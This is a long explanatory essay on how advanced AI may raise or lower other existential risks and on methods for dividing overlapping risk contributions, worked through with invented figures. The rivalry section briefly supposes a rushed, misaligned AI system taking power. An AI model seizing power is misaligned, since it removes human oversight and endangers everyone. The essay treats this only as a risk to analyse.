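### Rivalry between states

*Great power conflict*, a problem profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a new great-power war at about one in three over roughly 30 years. It argues that advanced AI could raise the risk by shifting the balance of power.

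AI also makes it harder for rivals to reach agreements. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellites can show how large a data center is but not what runs inside it. A government that can't tell how strong its rival is will find it hard to agree on terms that reflect each side's real strength, and either side may overestimate its chances in a war.

AI could lead to war most directly if a state attacked a rival to stop it from building AGI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, provides a framework for judging when states would be tempted to do this. A version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and finds the probability of war low in absolute terms. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial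 General Intelligence* gives another reason to doubt that war is likely. Armies adapt to their opponents, so even a perfect intelligence might not bring easy victories, and having AGI first may be less of an advantage than people assume.

Smaller wars could also draw in the great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, model this as a product:

chance of great-power war = rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join opposite sides × chance of escalation × (1 − chance of successful de-escalation)

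They give no numbers, but the last term shows why good crisis management can be fragile. If AI lowers the success rate of de-escalation from 99% to 98%, failures double, and so does the risk of a great-power war. Kempkey and colleagues think the Cold War passed without a great-power war because a constantly high risk was managed successfully, though sometimes only barely. They fear that AI will shorten the time for decisions and make it harder for great powers to restrain their allies or deny involvement.

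In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946, so there are many opportunities for such escalation. Smaller wars can also spread military skills to criminals and terrorists. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn more. But so far wars have spread human skill this way, not knowledge of AI. Kempkey and colleagues stress that they judge only whether a risk rises, not by how much.

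### How rivalry raises direct AI risk

Rivalry over AI can also make AI more dangerous. A government or company that fears losing a race has a reason to shorten safety tests and release a system it doesn't fully understand. If that system is misaligned and takes power, the result is a direct AI catastrophe, even though rivalry helped cause it.

A model from the research organization RAND treats each side's decision to speed up as a trade-off between the expected benefits of being first and the perceived risks. Leaders take fewer precautions when they expect large benefits and see little danger. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* reports that, under competitive pressure, safety research receives far less money than work on making AI more capable. This is consistent with the argument that competition reduces precautions but doesn't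 prove it, because companies might spend little on safety even without rivals.

War could weaken precautions further. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that armies under pressure would use less reliable AI systems and give them more authority to make up for missing staff. Failures would also be harder to notice in the confusion of war. They consider this the most speculative part of their study and do not try to quantify it. But an army might prefer predictable weapons to powerful ones, especially if an unreliable system could attack its own troops.

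In the invented example used earlier, direct AI risk is 6% and total risk is 9.73%. Suppose that one of the six percentage points of direct AI risk exists only because rivalry weakens precautions. Ending the rivalry would lower direct AI risk to 5% and total risk to 8.77%, a reduction of 0.96 points. But leaving direct AI risk at 6% and adding a separate entry of 1% for rivalry would count the same risk twice, raising the total to 10.63%.

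### The calculation for great-power war

Ord's estimate that great-power war contributes one in 60 gives a starting point for numbers. Suppose that AI accounts for a fifth of the chance of such a war:

1/5 × 1/60 = 1/300, or about 0.33 percentage points

"Accounts for a fifth" means that the chance of war would be a fifth lower without AI. Using 80,000 Hours' estimate, the chance over 30 years would fall from about 33% to 27%. If AI instead *raises* the chance by a fifth, from 100 units to 120, it accounts for 20 of the 120, or a sixth, and the result is 0.28 points.

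The one-fifth share is an assumption, but at least one published guess comes close to it. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* estimates that the pathways it describes make nuclear war about 30% more likely over the next 30 years. AI would then account for 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or 23%, of the total chance of nuclear war. The paper presents this estimate as a rough view, not a finding, and it covers nuclear war, not every war between great powers.

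The calculation also assumes that existential risk falls in proportion to the chance of war. Ord's one in 60 includes the harm from *fear* of war, and states facing a 27% chance of war would probably still arm themselves almost as heavily as states facing 33%, which would make AI's share smaller than 0.33 points. AI's share would be larger if wars that start over AI were unusually dangerous, for instance because both sides abandoned all caution in building AI.

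However large the share is, it already sits in other categories. This invented split shows where the points might belong:

| Category | Points added by great-power war | AI's fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Direct AI risk | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Pandemics | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear war | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Everything else | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.67 | 0.33 |

The nuclear figure has to be small because Ord's entire estimate for nuclear war is 0.1 points. An estimate of direct AI risk that accounts for rivalry between states already includes the 0.20 points, so at most 0.13 points remain for the amplification of other hazards.

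An estimator may not be able to add even those 0.13 points, because other estimates may already include some of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts cover any epidemic that people cause, including one from a weapons program prompted by a war, so adding the 0.10 points for pandemics would count that risk twice. Righetti's model leaves out states, so someone who relied on it alone would need to add the risk from state programs, along with AI's effect on that risk.

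The four chains also overlap. People who lose their jobs may be more receptive to disinformation, and disinformation can make rivalry worse. Kempkey and colleagues, who face the same difficulty, warn that treating pathways separately can count a shared cause more than once and can also miss how pathways reinforce each other.

### When do combined disasters matter?

Almost any problem could make another worse, so claims about indirect risk need some kind of test. The test Ord explained to Wiblin and colleagues starts from his point that two independent events, each with a 1 in 100 chance of happening, have only a 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) chance of both happening.

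A risk factor can matter much more if it changes one of the largest risks. Raising a 1 in 10 risk by a tenth adds one percentage point, which is 100 times the chance that two independent 1 in 100 events both happen. A risk factor can also matter by linking events that would otherwise be independent. If the first of those two events raised the chance of the second from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5, the chance of both would be 1 in 500.

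Ord found it hard to construct a combination that adds much risk. In one attempt, he imagined a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change that made natural pandemics ten times as dangerous. He put the existential risk from natural pandemics at about 1 in 10,000, so the combination adds:

1/20 × (10 − 1) × 1/10,000 = 0.0045 percentage points

Rivalry between states does well on this test because it affects direct AI risk and engineered pandemics, the two largest risks in Ord's table. Job loss does well only if it makes governments noticeably worse at managing those risks. A story in which unemployment leads to riots just as an unrelated pandemic arrives does badly. Wiblin suspected that people are drawn to such stories because each added detail makes them more vivid, even though it can only make them less likely. Ord thought Wiblin might be right but was wary of dismissing an argument as the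 product of bias.

Ord mentioned that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk considered climate change much more dangerous than he did, largely because of its indirect effects. Researchers who study *systemic risk*, the risk that arises from connections between parts of a system, object to treating disasters as separate events. In *Global systemic risk*, published by the Cambridge center, Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues argue that the causes of catastrophe interact, that small shocks can cascade, and that slow stresses wear down the world's ability to cope.

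EA Forum's *Compound existential risk* uses the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway, as an example. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights to the one where the planes collided, and the congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and takeoff. Multiplying the usual chance of an attack by the usual chance of a collision would have badly underestimated the danger, because the attack had disabled the safeguard of separate routes.

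The Federation of American Scientists treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and argues that AI may raise all three at once. If AI doubled each of them, the risk would be eight times as high. Estimating each effect separately and adding the increases would make it seem only four times as high.

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt et al., 2025) adds that connections between countries protect against small shocks but let large failures spread. A country with a bad harvest can import food, unless a wider crisis has stopped exports everywhere. Studying ordinary shocks may therefore lead people to underestimate the danger of extreme ones.

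This reply shows that it can be wrong to assume independence, but not how strong the links are. Ord's test already allows for links, and he said he was open to seeing the scariest cases that others could construct. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how strong the links are, and there is little evidence to settle it. *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, by Beard, Holt and colleagues, sets out to include indirect effects, but concedes that nobody can verify claims that climate change is an imminent threat to humanity. Claims about AI's effect on political stability are at least as hard to verify.

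### Stabilizing effects

AI could also make societies and international relations more stable. Faster economic growth would give governments more money for health care and for supporting workers who lose their jobs, though governments could also spend it on weapons. People may be less inclined to fight over shares of a growing economy. But the automation that produces the growth could also put people out of work, so the effect on unrest depends on who receives the gains.

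Better forecasting might help leaders see that a war would be long and costly before they start it. It would reduce the risk of war most if both sides trusted the same forecasts. If only one side had a forecast, that side could instead use it to choose the best moment to attack.

Negotiators could use AI to search for compromises that neither side had considered and to predict which terms the other side might accept. They would still need a way to check that the other side was keeping its promises. Kempkey and colleagues list crisis-management and verification tools among the measures that could limit the danger they describe. Tools that showed what a rival's data centers were doing, without exposing its secrets, would address the uncertainty that worries Delaney.

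Such tools could also help with agreements about AI itself. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticizes a proposal for great powers to enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack each other, and recommends mutual restraint and assurance instead. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to study the AI race and suggests that rivals may find reasons to cooperate if they recognize a shared danger from AI.

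To include these effects for great-power war, suppose the chance of war on the current path is 100 units. AI's harmful effects account for 20 of them, and its stabilizing effects have prevented another 8. Without AI, the chance would be 100 − 20 + 8 = 88 units, so AI's net effect is 12 units, or 12%. Multiplying this by Ord's 1.67 points gives 0.20 points, compared with 0.33 when only the harmful effects are counted. If AI prevented more than 20 units, its net contribution through great-power war would be negative.

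## How advanced AI could lower many risks at once

Some writers argue that a sufficiently capable and safe AI would reduce nearly every other risk to humanity, whereas a better vaccine or nuclear warning system reduces one. They usually have in mind *superintelligence*, an AI far better than the best human minds in almost every field. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that an aligned superintelligence could warn leaders about the consequences of major decisions, help them avoid wars and counter new bioweapons.

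If he is right, an estimate of AI's contribution to other catastrophic risks could need to include a large reduction in risk. The size of that reduction depends on how likely the protection is to come, and when.

### State risks and step risks

It helps to divide risks into state risks and step risks, a distinction that Bostrom probably originated, according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. A *state risk* comes from being in some condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A *step risk* comes from moving into a new condition, and humanity faces it once. The arrival of advanced AI is perhaps the clearest example.

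A state risk of 0.1% a year adds about one percentage point over ten years and two over twenty. A step risk of 5% is the same whether humanity takes the step now or in twenty years, unless people use the time to make the step safer.

Some step risks turn into state risks. Building the first nuclear weapons was a step, and the risk of nuclear war has lasted as long as the weapons have. Engineered pandemics may follow the same pattern. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) classes them as a step risk, but people would remain able to make dangerous viruses long after they first learned how. A protective AI that arrived after that point would be too late to prevent the step, but it could still end the state risk.

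### The argument from order of arrival

The case for wanting safe, advanced AI sooner has three parts:

1. Humanity faces other risks that grow the longer it remains exposed to them.
2. Safe, advanced AI would end those risks or greatly shrink them.
3. Each year without such an AI therefore adds risk that an earlier arrival would have avoided.

This works directly for state risks, but for step risks it depends on which technology comes first. Suppose a new biotechnology carries a one-time risk of 3% and superintelligence one of 10%. If the biotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, with a chance of 0.97 × 0.90, or 87.3%. If superintelligence comes first and makes the biotechnology harmless, the chance is 90%.

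McAleese calls this the "reordering" strategy. His main objection is that it leaves less time to make AI safe. In the illustration, if hurrying raised the risk from superintelligence to 13%, the chance of survival would fall to 87% and the benefit would be gone. He prefers *differential technological development*, Bostrom's term for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This approach could change the order without shortening the time for safety research, but it would require coordination that McAleese admits may be hard to achieve.

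*Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), applies a more general version of the argument to technology as a whole. If the risk in any year depends on the level of technology, faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. Getting through a stage with a yearly risk of 0.1% in ten years instead of twenty cuts the total risk from about 2% to 1%. But faster progress improves the odds of long-term survival only if the yearly risk eventually falls toward zero. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, however fast technology advances.

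For step risks, their result is ambiguous. If a risky experiment is equally dangerous whenever it happens, doing it sooner doesn't change the risk. Their argument for speed also assumes that all technologies accelerate together. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while a dangerous technology speeds up, and the acceleration makes an eventual catastrophe certain. Faster progress in AI could have a similar effect if safety research didn't keep up.

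### What a year's delay would change

To quantify the trade-off, McAleese guesses that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This is between the 90% or more that he considers possible with no safety research and Ord's estimate of 10%, which accounts for a great deal of future effort. He also guesses that researchers would need about 50 years to bring the risk close to zero. If they progress steadily, each year of delay would lower AI risk by one percentage point.

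Delaying advanced AI by a year means another year of exposure to all other risks. Ord puts the total risk from natural hazards at 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percentage points a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a separate estimate that is close to Ord's. It puts the natural risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on past natural catastrophes and on how long mammal species usually survive. If natural hazards are the only other risk counted, a year of safety research removes 10,000 times as much risk as the delay adds.

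The comparison gets closer as more hazards enter it:

| Other risks included | Risk added by a year's delay | One point of AI risk is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards | 0.0001 points | 10,000 |
| Also nuclear war, environmental damage and other state risks | 0.003 points | about 300 |
| Also engineered pandemics | 0.037 points | 27 |
| Also other dangerous technologies, including unforeseen ones | 0.09 points | 11 |

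McAleese gives yearly figures only for the state risks. The last two rows spread Ord's estimates for the other hazards evenly over a century. This is crude, because a year's delay adds the full step risk of any technology that arrives that year, and no step risk if none arrives. But it is a reasonable start as an average over unknown arrival dates.

Engineered pandemics affect the result far more than nuclear war, which adds only 0.001 points a year, but delay is still the better choice in every row. McAleese is more cautious about the last row. He notes that the other dangerous technologies carry a combined risk of about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI, and says that faster AI progress might lower total risk if theirs turned out to be higher or were rising. However, the decision whether to delay by one year should depend on how much safer AI becomes in that year, not on risk totals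 for the century. If research cannot reduce a high AI risk, that risk does not justify a one-year delay, though it may be a reason never to build the system.

The result therefore depends mostly on the figure of one point a year, which is also the weakest number in the calculation. Cutting the risk from 50% to 49% is presumably much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. McAleese expects a growing number of researchers, and better knowledge of what the final systems will look like, to make up for this, but he calls the constant rate a guess. Delay could also make AI more dangerous, because computing power would keep getting cheaper and more groups could then afford to build a superintelligence, including groups with no safety team. McAleese discusses this danger but doesn't account for it in the one-point figure.

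Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first systems capable of full AGI exist, when researchers can study those systems directly, and then to slow down within a few years. A year's pause at that stage might remove several times as much risk as a year's delay now.

The background risk is also uncertain. *Superintelligence 27*, notes from a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, reports that he then judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. In 2026 he wrote that the background risk seems likely to increase as other powerful technologies emerge. Ord's estimates may already allow for a safe AI that protects humanity later in the century. If so, more of the risk must fall in the earlier decades. If all of it fell in the first 50 years, a year's delay would add 0.18 points instead of 0.09. But part of Ord's figure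 for engineered pandemics presumably comes from the misuse of AI, and slower AI progress would postpone that part. The background risk would have to be about 11 times as high as in the last row to reverse the result by itself.

### Protection only if the transition succeeds

Advanced AI can protect people from other risks, such as pandemics, only if the transition to it succeeds, so its protective effect has to be multiplied by the probability of success. The lower that probability, the less protection is lost by waiting. In McAleese's calculation, a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had only a 50% chance of providing any protection, so a year's delay would have given up 0.045 points of protection, not 0.09.

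In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder turns this into a general rule. Humanity improves its chance of survival by waiting as long as:

yearly fall in AI risk ÷ (1 − AI risk) > yearly background risk

In Binder's example, each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk, and the background risk is 0.1% a year. When AI risk is 50%, another year of research removes five percentage points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. Once AI risk has fallen to about 1%, another year removes only 0.1 percentage points, which no longer exceeds the background risk. On these assumptions, humanity should accept an AI risk of at most about 1%.

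How long to wait under this rule also depends heavily on McAleese's assumption that AI risk falls in a straight line. If it falls by one percentage point a year, waiting is worthwhile until it reaches zero, after 50 years. If each year instead removed 2% of the remaining risk, the first year's drop would be the same, but waiting would stop being worthwhile once the risk had fallen to about 4%, after about 120 years.

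Both models also assume that a successful AI ends all other existential risk. McAleese says this follows from the definition of an aligned superintelligence, which would be powerful enough to remove every danger and would pose none itself. But that definition doesn't guarantee that anyone will build such a system. If the AI people build removes only half of the other risks, waiting for it adds only half as much risk as the models assume.

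Bostrom's estimates of the best time to launch cannot settle this question, because he asks what would be best for people alive today, most of whom will otherwise die of old age or disease. His models can therefore favor launching at once, even when the chance of catastrophe is substantial. The calculation here excludes deaths from old age and disease because they are not existential risks.

### The dangerous years before it

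The systems that come just before superintelligence may be able to cause large-scale harm but not to prevent it. Bostrom mentions new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones, political turmoil and a major war over AI as possible results. He thinks if death rates change sharply around that time, they are more likely to rise than to fall. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* argues that people cannot always leave the problems of very rapid AI progress for future AI systems to solve. Some will presumably arrive before those systems do.

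The net effect then depends on how long this period lasts. As an invented example, suppose that, compared with a world without further AI, AI adds 0.04 points a year to the risk of pandemics and war until a safe superintelligence arrives, and removes 0.02 points a year afterward.

| Safe superintelligence arrives after | Risk added before | Risk removed by the end of the century | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
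| 20 years | 0.8 points | 1.6 points | −0.8 points |
| 33 years | 1.3 points | 1.3 points | about 0 |
| 50 years | 2.0 points | 1.0 point | +1.0 point |

Whether advanced AI raises or lowers total risk also depends on how many years the estimate covers. If it arrives after 50 years, counting two centuries instead of one triples the risk it removes to 3 points, which changes the net effect from +1 to −1. Binder extends this reasoning to an unlimited future, arguing that if some background risk lasted forever, humanity would eventually succumb to it, so any gamble that could end that risk would be worth taking at some point, however dangerous. An estimate for the next hundred years leaves out most of this protection, which may make up nearly all of an estimate for the whole future.

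A delay can postpone the dangerous period or lengthen it, depending on when it happens. Slowing all AI progress early postpones the harmful systems along with the protective one. A pause just before superintelligence leaves the harmful systems in use and makes the dangerous period longer. With the invented figures, each year of such a pause adds 0.06 points of risk, 0.04 from continued harm and 0.02 from missing protection. This is one reason Bostrom prefers short pauses at that stage. But a year's pause would still lower total risk if research on the finished system during that year removed a whole point of AI risk.

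### Is the protection due to AI or to good governance?

Alignment alone doesn't guarantee protection, because an AI that faithfully does what its users want will help with an attack if they want one. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is that superintelligence would give people power and make it easy for them to create dangerous technologies, whether or not any system escapes control. He adds that much work on alignment speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. On this view, the transition to advanced AI could succeed technically and still leave the world more dangerous.

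Even a government with no wish to cause harm may launch too early. Binder points out that most decision-makers care more about their own survival than about humanity's, and that they can be destroyed in more ways than humanity can. Suppose a government believes its enemies have a 1% chance of destroying it each year. By Binder's rule, with the same rate of safety progress, it would accept an AI risk of up to 9%, while humanity as a whole should accept only 1%. If a new safety technique cut the risk from 12% to 5%, the government would launch immediately, and everyone would face a 5% risk that waiting longer could have reduced to 1%.

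An estimator can allow for all of this by starting with the risks that AI might prevent and scaling them down. In the invented example used throughout, pandemics and nuclear war carry a combined risk of about 2.6% over a century without further AI. Suppose that half of that risk falls after superintelligence arrives, that the system could prevent 80% of that half, and that there is a 60% chance that people will build and use the system in a way that achieves this. The direct AI risk is 6%, as before, which leaves a 94% chance of surviving the transition.

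| What counts as protection | Points |
|---|---|
| All pandemic and nuclear risk over the century | 2.6 |
| Only the half after superintelligence arrives | 1.3 |
| Only the 80% it could prevent | 1.04 |
| Multiplied by the 60% chance that people use it this way | 0.62 |
| Multiplied by the 94% chance of surviving the transition | 0.59 |

The estimated reduction in other risks from AI thus falls from 2.6 points to about 0.6. The formula for total risk in the invented example already includes the last multiplication, by 0.94, so the estimator should subtract 0.62 from pandemic and nuclear risk there to avoid applying it twice. The table also omits any pandemics and wars that AI itself makes more likely. If a later system prevented those, AI would amplify those risks less, but the world would be no safer than if AI had never advanced.

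Compared with a world without further AI, the 0.59 points of protection lower AI's net contribution to risk. Suppose better governance would raise the chance of good use from 60% to 90%. The protection would grow to 0.88 points, so AI on its current course provides 0.29 points less protection than it would in that well-governed world. Those 0.29 points can be credited to governance, but only because there is an advanced AI to govern. An estimator who subtracts the full 0.88 points from AI's risk and also credits governance with the 0.29 points counts the 0.29 twice.

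## Dividing the credit when contributions overlap

In the invented example, total existential risk over the century is 9.73%. An analyst can remove one cause at a time and see how much of that risk disappears:

| Cause removed | Risk that remains | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Further AI | 2.59% | 7.14 points |
| Pandemics | 6.94% | 2.79 points |
| Nuclear war | 8.82% | 0.91 points |
| Sum of contributions | | 10.85 points |

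The three contributions add up to 1.12 points more than the total. As percentages of the total, they are 73%, 29% and 9%, or about 111% together. The arithmetic is right, but the contributions need not add up to the total. Each is a measure of how much safer humanity would be without that one cause, so each compares the present course with a different world.

### Why the contributions don't add up

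The contributions overlap partly because AI amplifies other risks. On balance, it adds one percentage point to pandemic risk and 0.4 points to nuclear risk. Removing either further AI or pandemics would prevent a pandemic that terrorists could start only with AI's help, so that pandemic counts toward both contributions. Without direct AI risk, the combined risk from pandemics and nuclear war is 3.97%. Without AI's influence on them as well, it falls to 2.59%. The difference of 1.38 points is counted in AI's contribution and again in the contributions of pandemics and nuclear war.

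Competing hazards have the opposite effect. In some possible futures, two hazards would each have ended humanity's prospects, so removing only one would not prevent the catastrophe. These futures make up 0.27% of the possibilities in the example, and they count toward the total but not toward any hazard's contribution. If AI had no influence on pandemics or nuclear war, the contributions would be 5.76, 2.79 and 0.91 points, and their sum of 9.47 would be 0.27 below the total. Amplification adds 1.38 points to AI's contribution, which turns the shortfall into an excess of 1.12. Some figures don't add exactly because of rounding.

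Competing hazards also limit what partial improvements can achieve. Suppose better vaccines cut pandemic risk from 3% to 2%. The total falls by less than one point, because the improvement only helps if humanity also escapes the other two hazards:

1 point × 0.94 × 0.99 = 0.93 points

The missing 0.07 points represent cases where humanity survives a pandemic that would have ended its prospects, but an AI catastrophe or a nuclear war ends those prospects anyway.

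Ord notes in Appendix D of *The Precipice* that such effects are small when all the risks are small. They become large when one risk is high. With two independent risks of 90% and 10%, the total risk is 91%. Removing the larger risk lowers the total by 81 points and removing the smaller lowers it by one, so the two contributions add up to 82 points, nine short of the total.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out what this means for someone dividing a budget among several independent risks. Humanity has to survive all of them, so the chance of survival is a product. If the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, even though it adds far fewer points:

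9% × 40% = 3.6%, but 4% × 80% = 3.2%

Their rule is to divide the chance of surviving each risk by its *addressability*, which is how much that chance rises for each dollar spent, and to fund the risk with the lowest ratio first. If a dollar removed the same amount of risk from any hazard in the invented example, all the money would go to direct AI risk until it had fallen from 6% to 3%, and any further money would be split equally between AI and pandemics. But the advantage of following the rule would be small, because removing one percentage point of direct AI risk lowers the total by 0.96 points, compared with 0.93 for pandemics and 0.91 for nuclear war.

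Elga and colleagues also tested whether people follow the rule. In three versions of an experiment, 2,072 people divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks. They spread the money more evenly than they should have and gave too little weight to the chance of surviving each risk. Their choices did not improve when they were told how many times greater the chance of surviving a risk would be if they spent the whole budget on it. Survival chances in these tasks could range from 1% to 99%, so mistakes mattered more than they would for risks as small as those in the example. The participants were Americans recruited online, not policymakers.

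Over longer periods, competing hazards can matter much more. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) reworks an estimate for a $250 billion program that cuts biological risk by a relative 1%. One version of the original model put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved, assuming humanity would otherwise last a million years. Thorstad adds the other existential risks. If total risk is 20% per century, humanity can expect to last about four more centuries, and the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If total risk is 1% per century, the cost hardly changes. The higher figures depend on the risk staying at 20% in every later century, which people who think the danger is temporary would reject.

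### The same problem in epidemiology

When causes overlap, the shares attributed to them can add up to more than 100%, a problem epidemiologists have dealt with for decades. *Educational note* gives the example of phenylketonuria, a disease that causes intellectual disability and requires both certain genes and a diet high in phenylalanine, a component of protein. Removing either would prevent every case, so each has an attributable fraction of 100%. *The causal pie model* gives an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, in which an electric light needs a bulb, a wire, a switch that is on, a power grid and a power source. Each is fully responsible for the light, for a total of "500% causality", and such a sum has no upper limit.

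Attributable fractions can add up to too much simply because they were calculated against different totals. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* describes a population in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their cancer risk and a different 30% have one that triples it. A standard formula gives attributable fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%. These add up to 54.2%, but removing both exposures would prevent only about 44% of cases. The paper uses this example to show that fractions may not add up even if nobody has both exposures, but the mismatch arises because the formula calculates each fraction as if the other exposure did not exist, and so divides by too few cases. Dividing by the actual number of cases gives 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up to the correct 44.4%. Before looking for an overlap between AI and other hazards, analysts should check that they measured every contribution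 against the same total.

Even correct fractions can mislead people who assume they must add up to 100%. According to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, researchers attributed about 25% of breast cancer to the major known risk factors, and some people concluded that the other 75% had unknown causes. But the known factors may cause cancer only in combination with unknown ones, so the unknown factors could account for much more than 75%. In the invented example, the attributable fractions are 73% for AI and 29% for pandemics, which already total more than 100%.

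The same paper discusses the distinction between *excess* cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, and *etiologic* cases, in which the exposure helped cause the disease. The numbers of the two can differ because, as *Sufficient component cause simulations* explains, a person may have several complete sets of causes, each enough to produce the disease. The first set to be completed causes the disease, but without it another set would have. Similarly, suppose that a pandemic ends humanity's prospects in 2050, and that without it a nuclear war would have done so in 2080. The pandemic is the cause, but preventing it would not lower the risk for the century.

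Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed two ways to divide a combined effect in 1995. A *sequential attributable fraction* measures what removing one exposure adds after others are already gone:

sequential fraction = (cases before removing the exposure − cases after removing it) ÷ cases at present

*Attributable fractions used for partitioning risk and evaluating disease prevention* (Eide, 2008) gives the example of an Italian study of breast cancer. The study estimated that a higher intake of beta-carotene for everyone might prevent 15.0% of cases, and that adding more vitamin E would raise this to 21.5%. The sequential fraction for vitamin E is therefore 6.5% when it is counted second, but it might be different if vitamin E were counted first.

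In *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (2020), Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell use diet and high blood pressure as causes of stroke to give two reasons why the order of removing causes matters. Improving everyone's diet first prevents some strokes that lowering blood pressure would also have prevented. It also lowers blood pressure, so there is less high blood pressure left to remove. In the invented example, AI has the second effect. Removing AI first lowers pandemic risk from 3% to 2%, so removing pandemics afterwards reduces risk by less.

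Ferguson and colleagues define these fractions in terms of potential outcomes (what would have happened to each person if an exposure had always been absent) and calculate them with Pearl's "do" operator. The sequential fractions add up to the fraction for removing all the exposures together, whatever order an analyst chooses. An *average attributable fraction* is the mean of an exposure's sequential fractions over every possible order. Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009) applied both methods to cardiovascular disease in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*. The number of orders grows very quickly as exposures are added. The ten stroke risk factors that Ferguson and colleagues studied can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, so they recommend averaging over a random sample of at least 1,000.

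### Leaving the contributions unsummed

Ord handles overlap by estimating contributions separately and never adding them. He lists direct risks in one table and treats great-power war as a risk factor whose 1.7 points are already included in those risks. In the invented example, AI contributes 7.14 points and pandemics contribute 2.79, and both figures are correct. One advantage is that AI's figure stays the same however an analyst sorts the other causes.

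To find the combined contribution of two causes, an analyst has to remove both at once. Without further AI or pandemics, only the basic nuclear risk of 0.6% remains, so together they contribute 9.13 points. Adding their separate contributions would give about 9.9 points, more than the total risk.

The drawback is that people tend to add such figures up. Someone who reads in one report that AI accounts for 73% of existential risk, and in another that pandemics account for 29%, will probably think one of the reports is wrong because the total exceeds 100%. A warning not to add the figures helps only if it appears wherever they are quoted.

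### Removing the causes in a fixed order

A sequence of removals always adds up to the total, because each step starts where the last one ended. There are six possible orders in the example:

| Order of removal | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, pandemics, nuclear war | 7.14 | 1.99 | 0.60 | 9.73 |
| AI, nuclear war, pandemics | 7.14 | 2.00 | 0.59 | 9.73 |
| Pandemics, AI, nuclear war | 6.34 | 2.79 | 0.60 | 9.73 |
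| Pandemics, nuclear war, AI | 6.00 | 2.79 | 0.94 | 9.73 |
| Nuclear war, AI, pandemics | 6.82 | 2.00 | 0.91 | 9.73 |
| Nuclear war, pandemics, AI | 6.00 | 2.82 | 0.91 | 9.73 |

If AI is removed first, it gets 7.14 points, which include everything it adds to the other hazards. If it is removed last, it gets only the 6 points of direct AI risk. Pandemics get their highest figure, 2.82 points, when they are removed after nuclear war but before AI. In this example, pandemics and nuclear war interact only as competing causes of death, so removing nuclear war first means that fewer people saved from a pandemic die in a war instead.

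Each field puts its own cause first, so AI analysts get 7.14 points, biosecurity analysts get 2.79 and nuclear analysts get 0.91. These contributions add up to too much because they double count the overlap. Using a single order would prevent this, but the analysts would have to agree on whose cause comes first.

In health policy, a plan may set the order in which risks are removed. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* suggests that sequential fractions are useful when health programs will start one after another. No government plans to remove AI, pandemics and nuclear war in sequence, but one that has already decided to strengthen its pandemic defenses can reasonably ask what an AI policy would add afterward.

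Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, propose dividing the combined fraction according to a sequence of effects. In the invented example, AI affects pandemics and nuclear war but isn't affected by them, so removing AI first would follow the direction of influence. In reality, though, rivalry between states can lead to careless AI development, and advances in AI can worsen that rivalry, so neither clearly comes first.

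A fixed order can also reward strategic behavior. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, imagines two donors, Alice and Bob, who must each give $1,000 for a project to go ahead. Alice waits until Bob has paid and then claims the whole benefit, because without her payment his would have achieved nothing. In another example, a government builds vaccination centers and a charity reminds people to use them. Whichever acts second can claim all the vaccinations that need both, even though the order doesn't change the result.

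### Shapley values

The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them. In this case it is the same calculation as the average attributable fraction, except in percentage points instead of fractions. For each cause, it is the mean of the six figures in its column:

AI: (7.14 + 7.14 + 6.34 + 6.00 + 6.82 + 6.00) ÷ 6 = 6.57 points

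Pandemics: (1.99 + 2.00 + 2.79 + 2.79 + 2.00 + 2.82) ÷ 6 = 2.40 points

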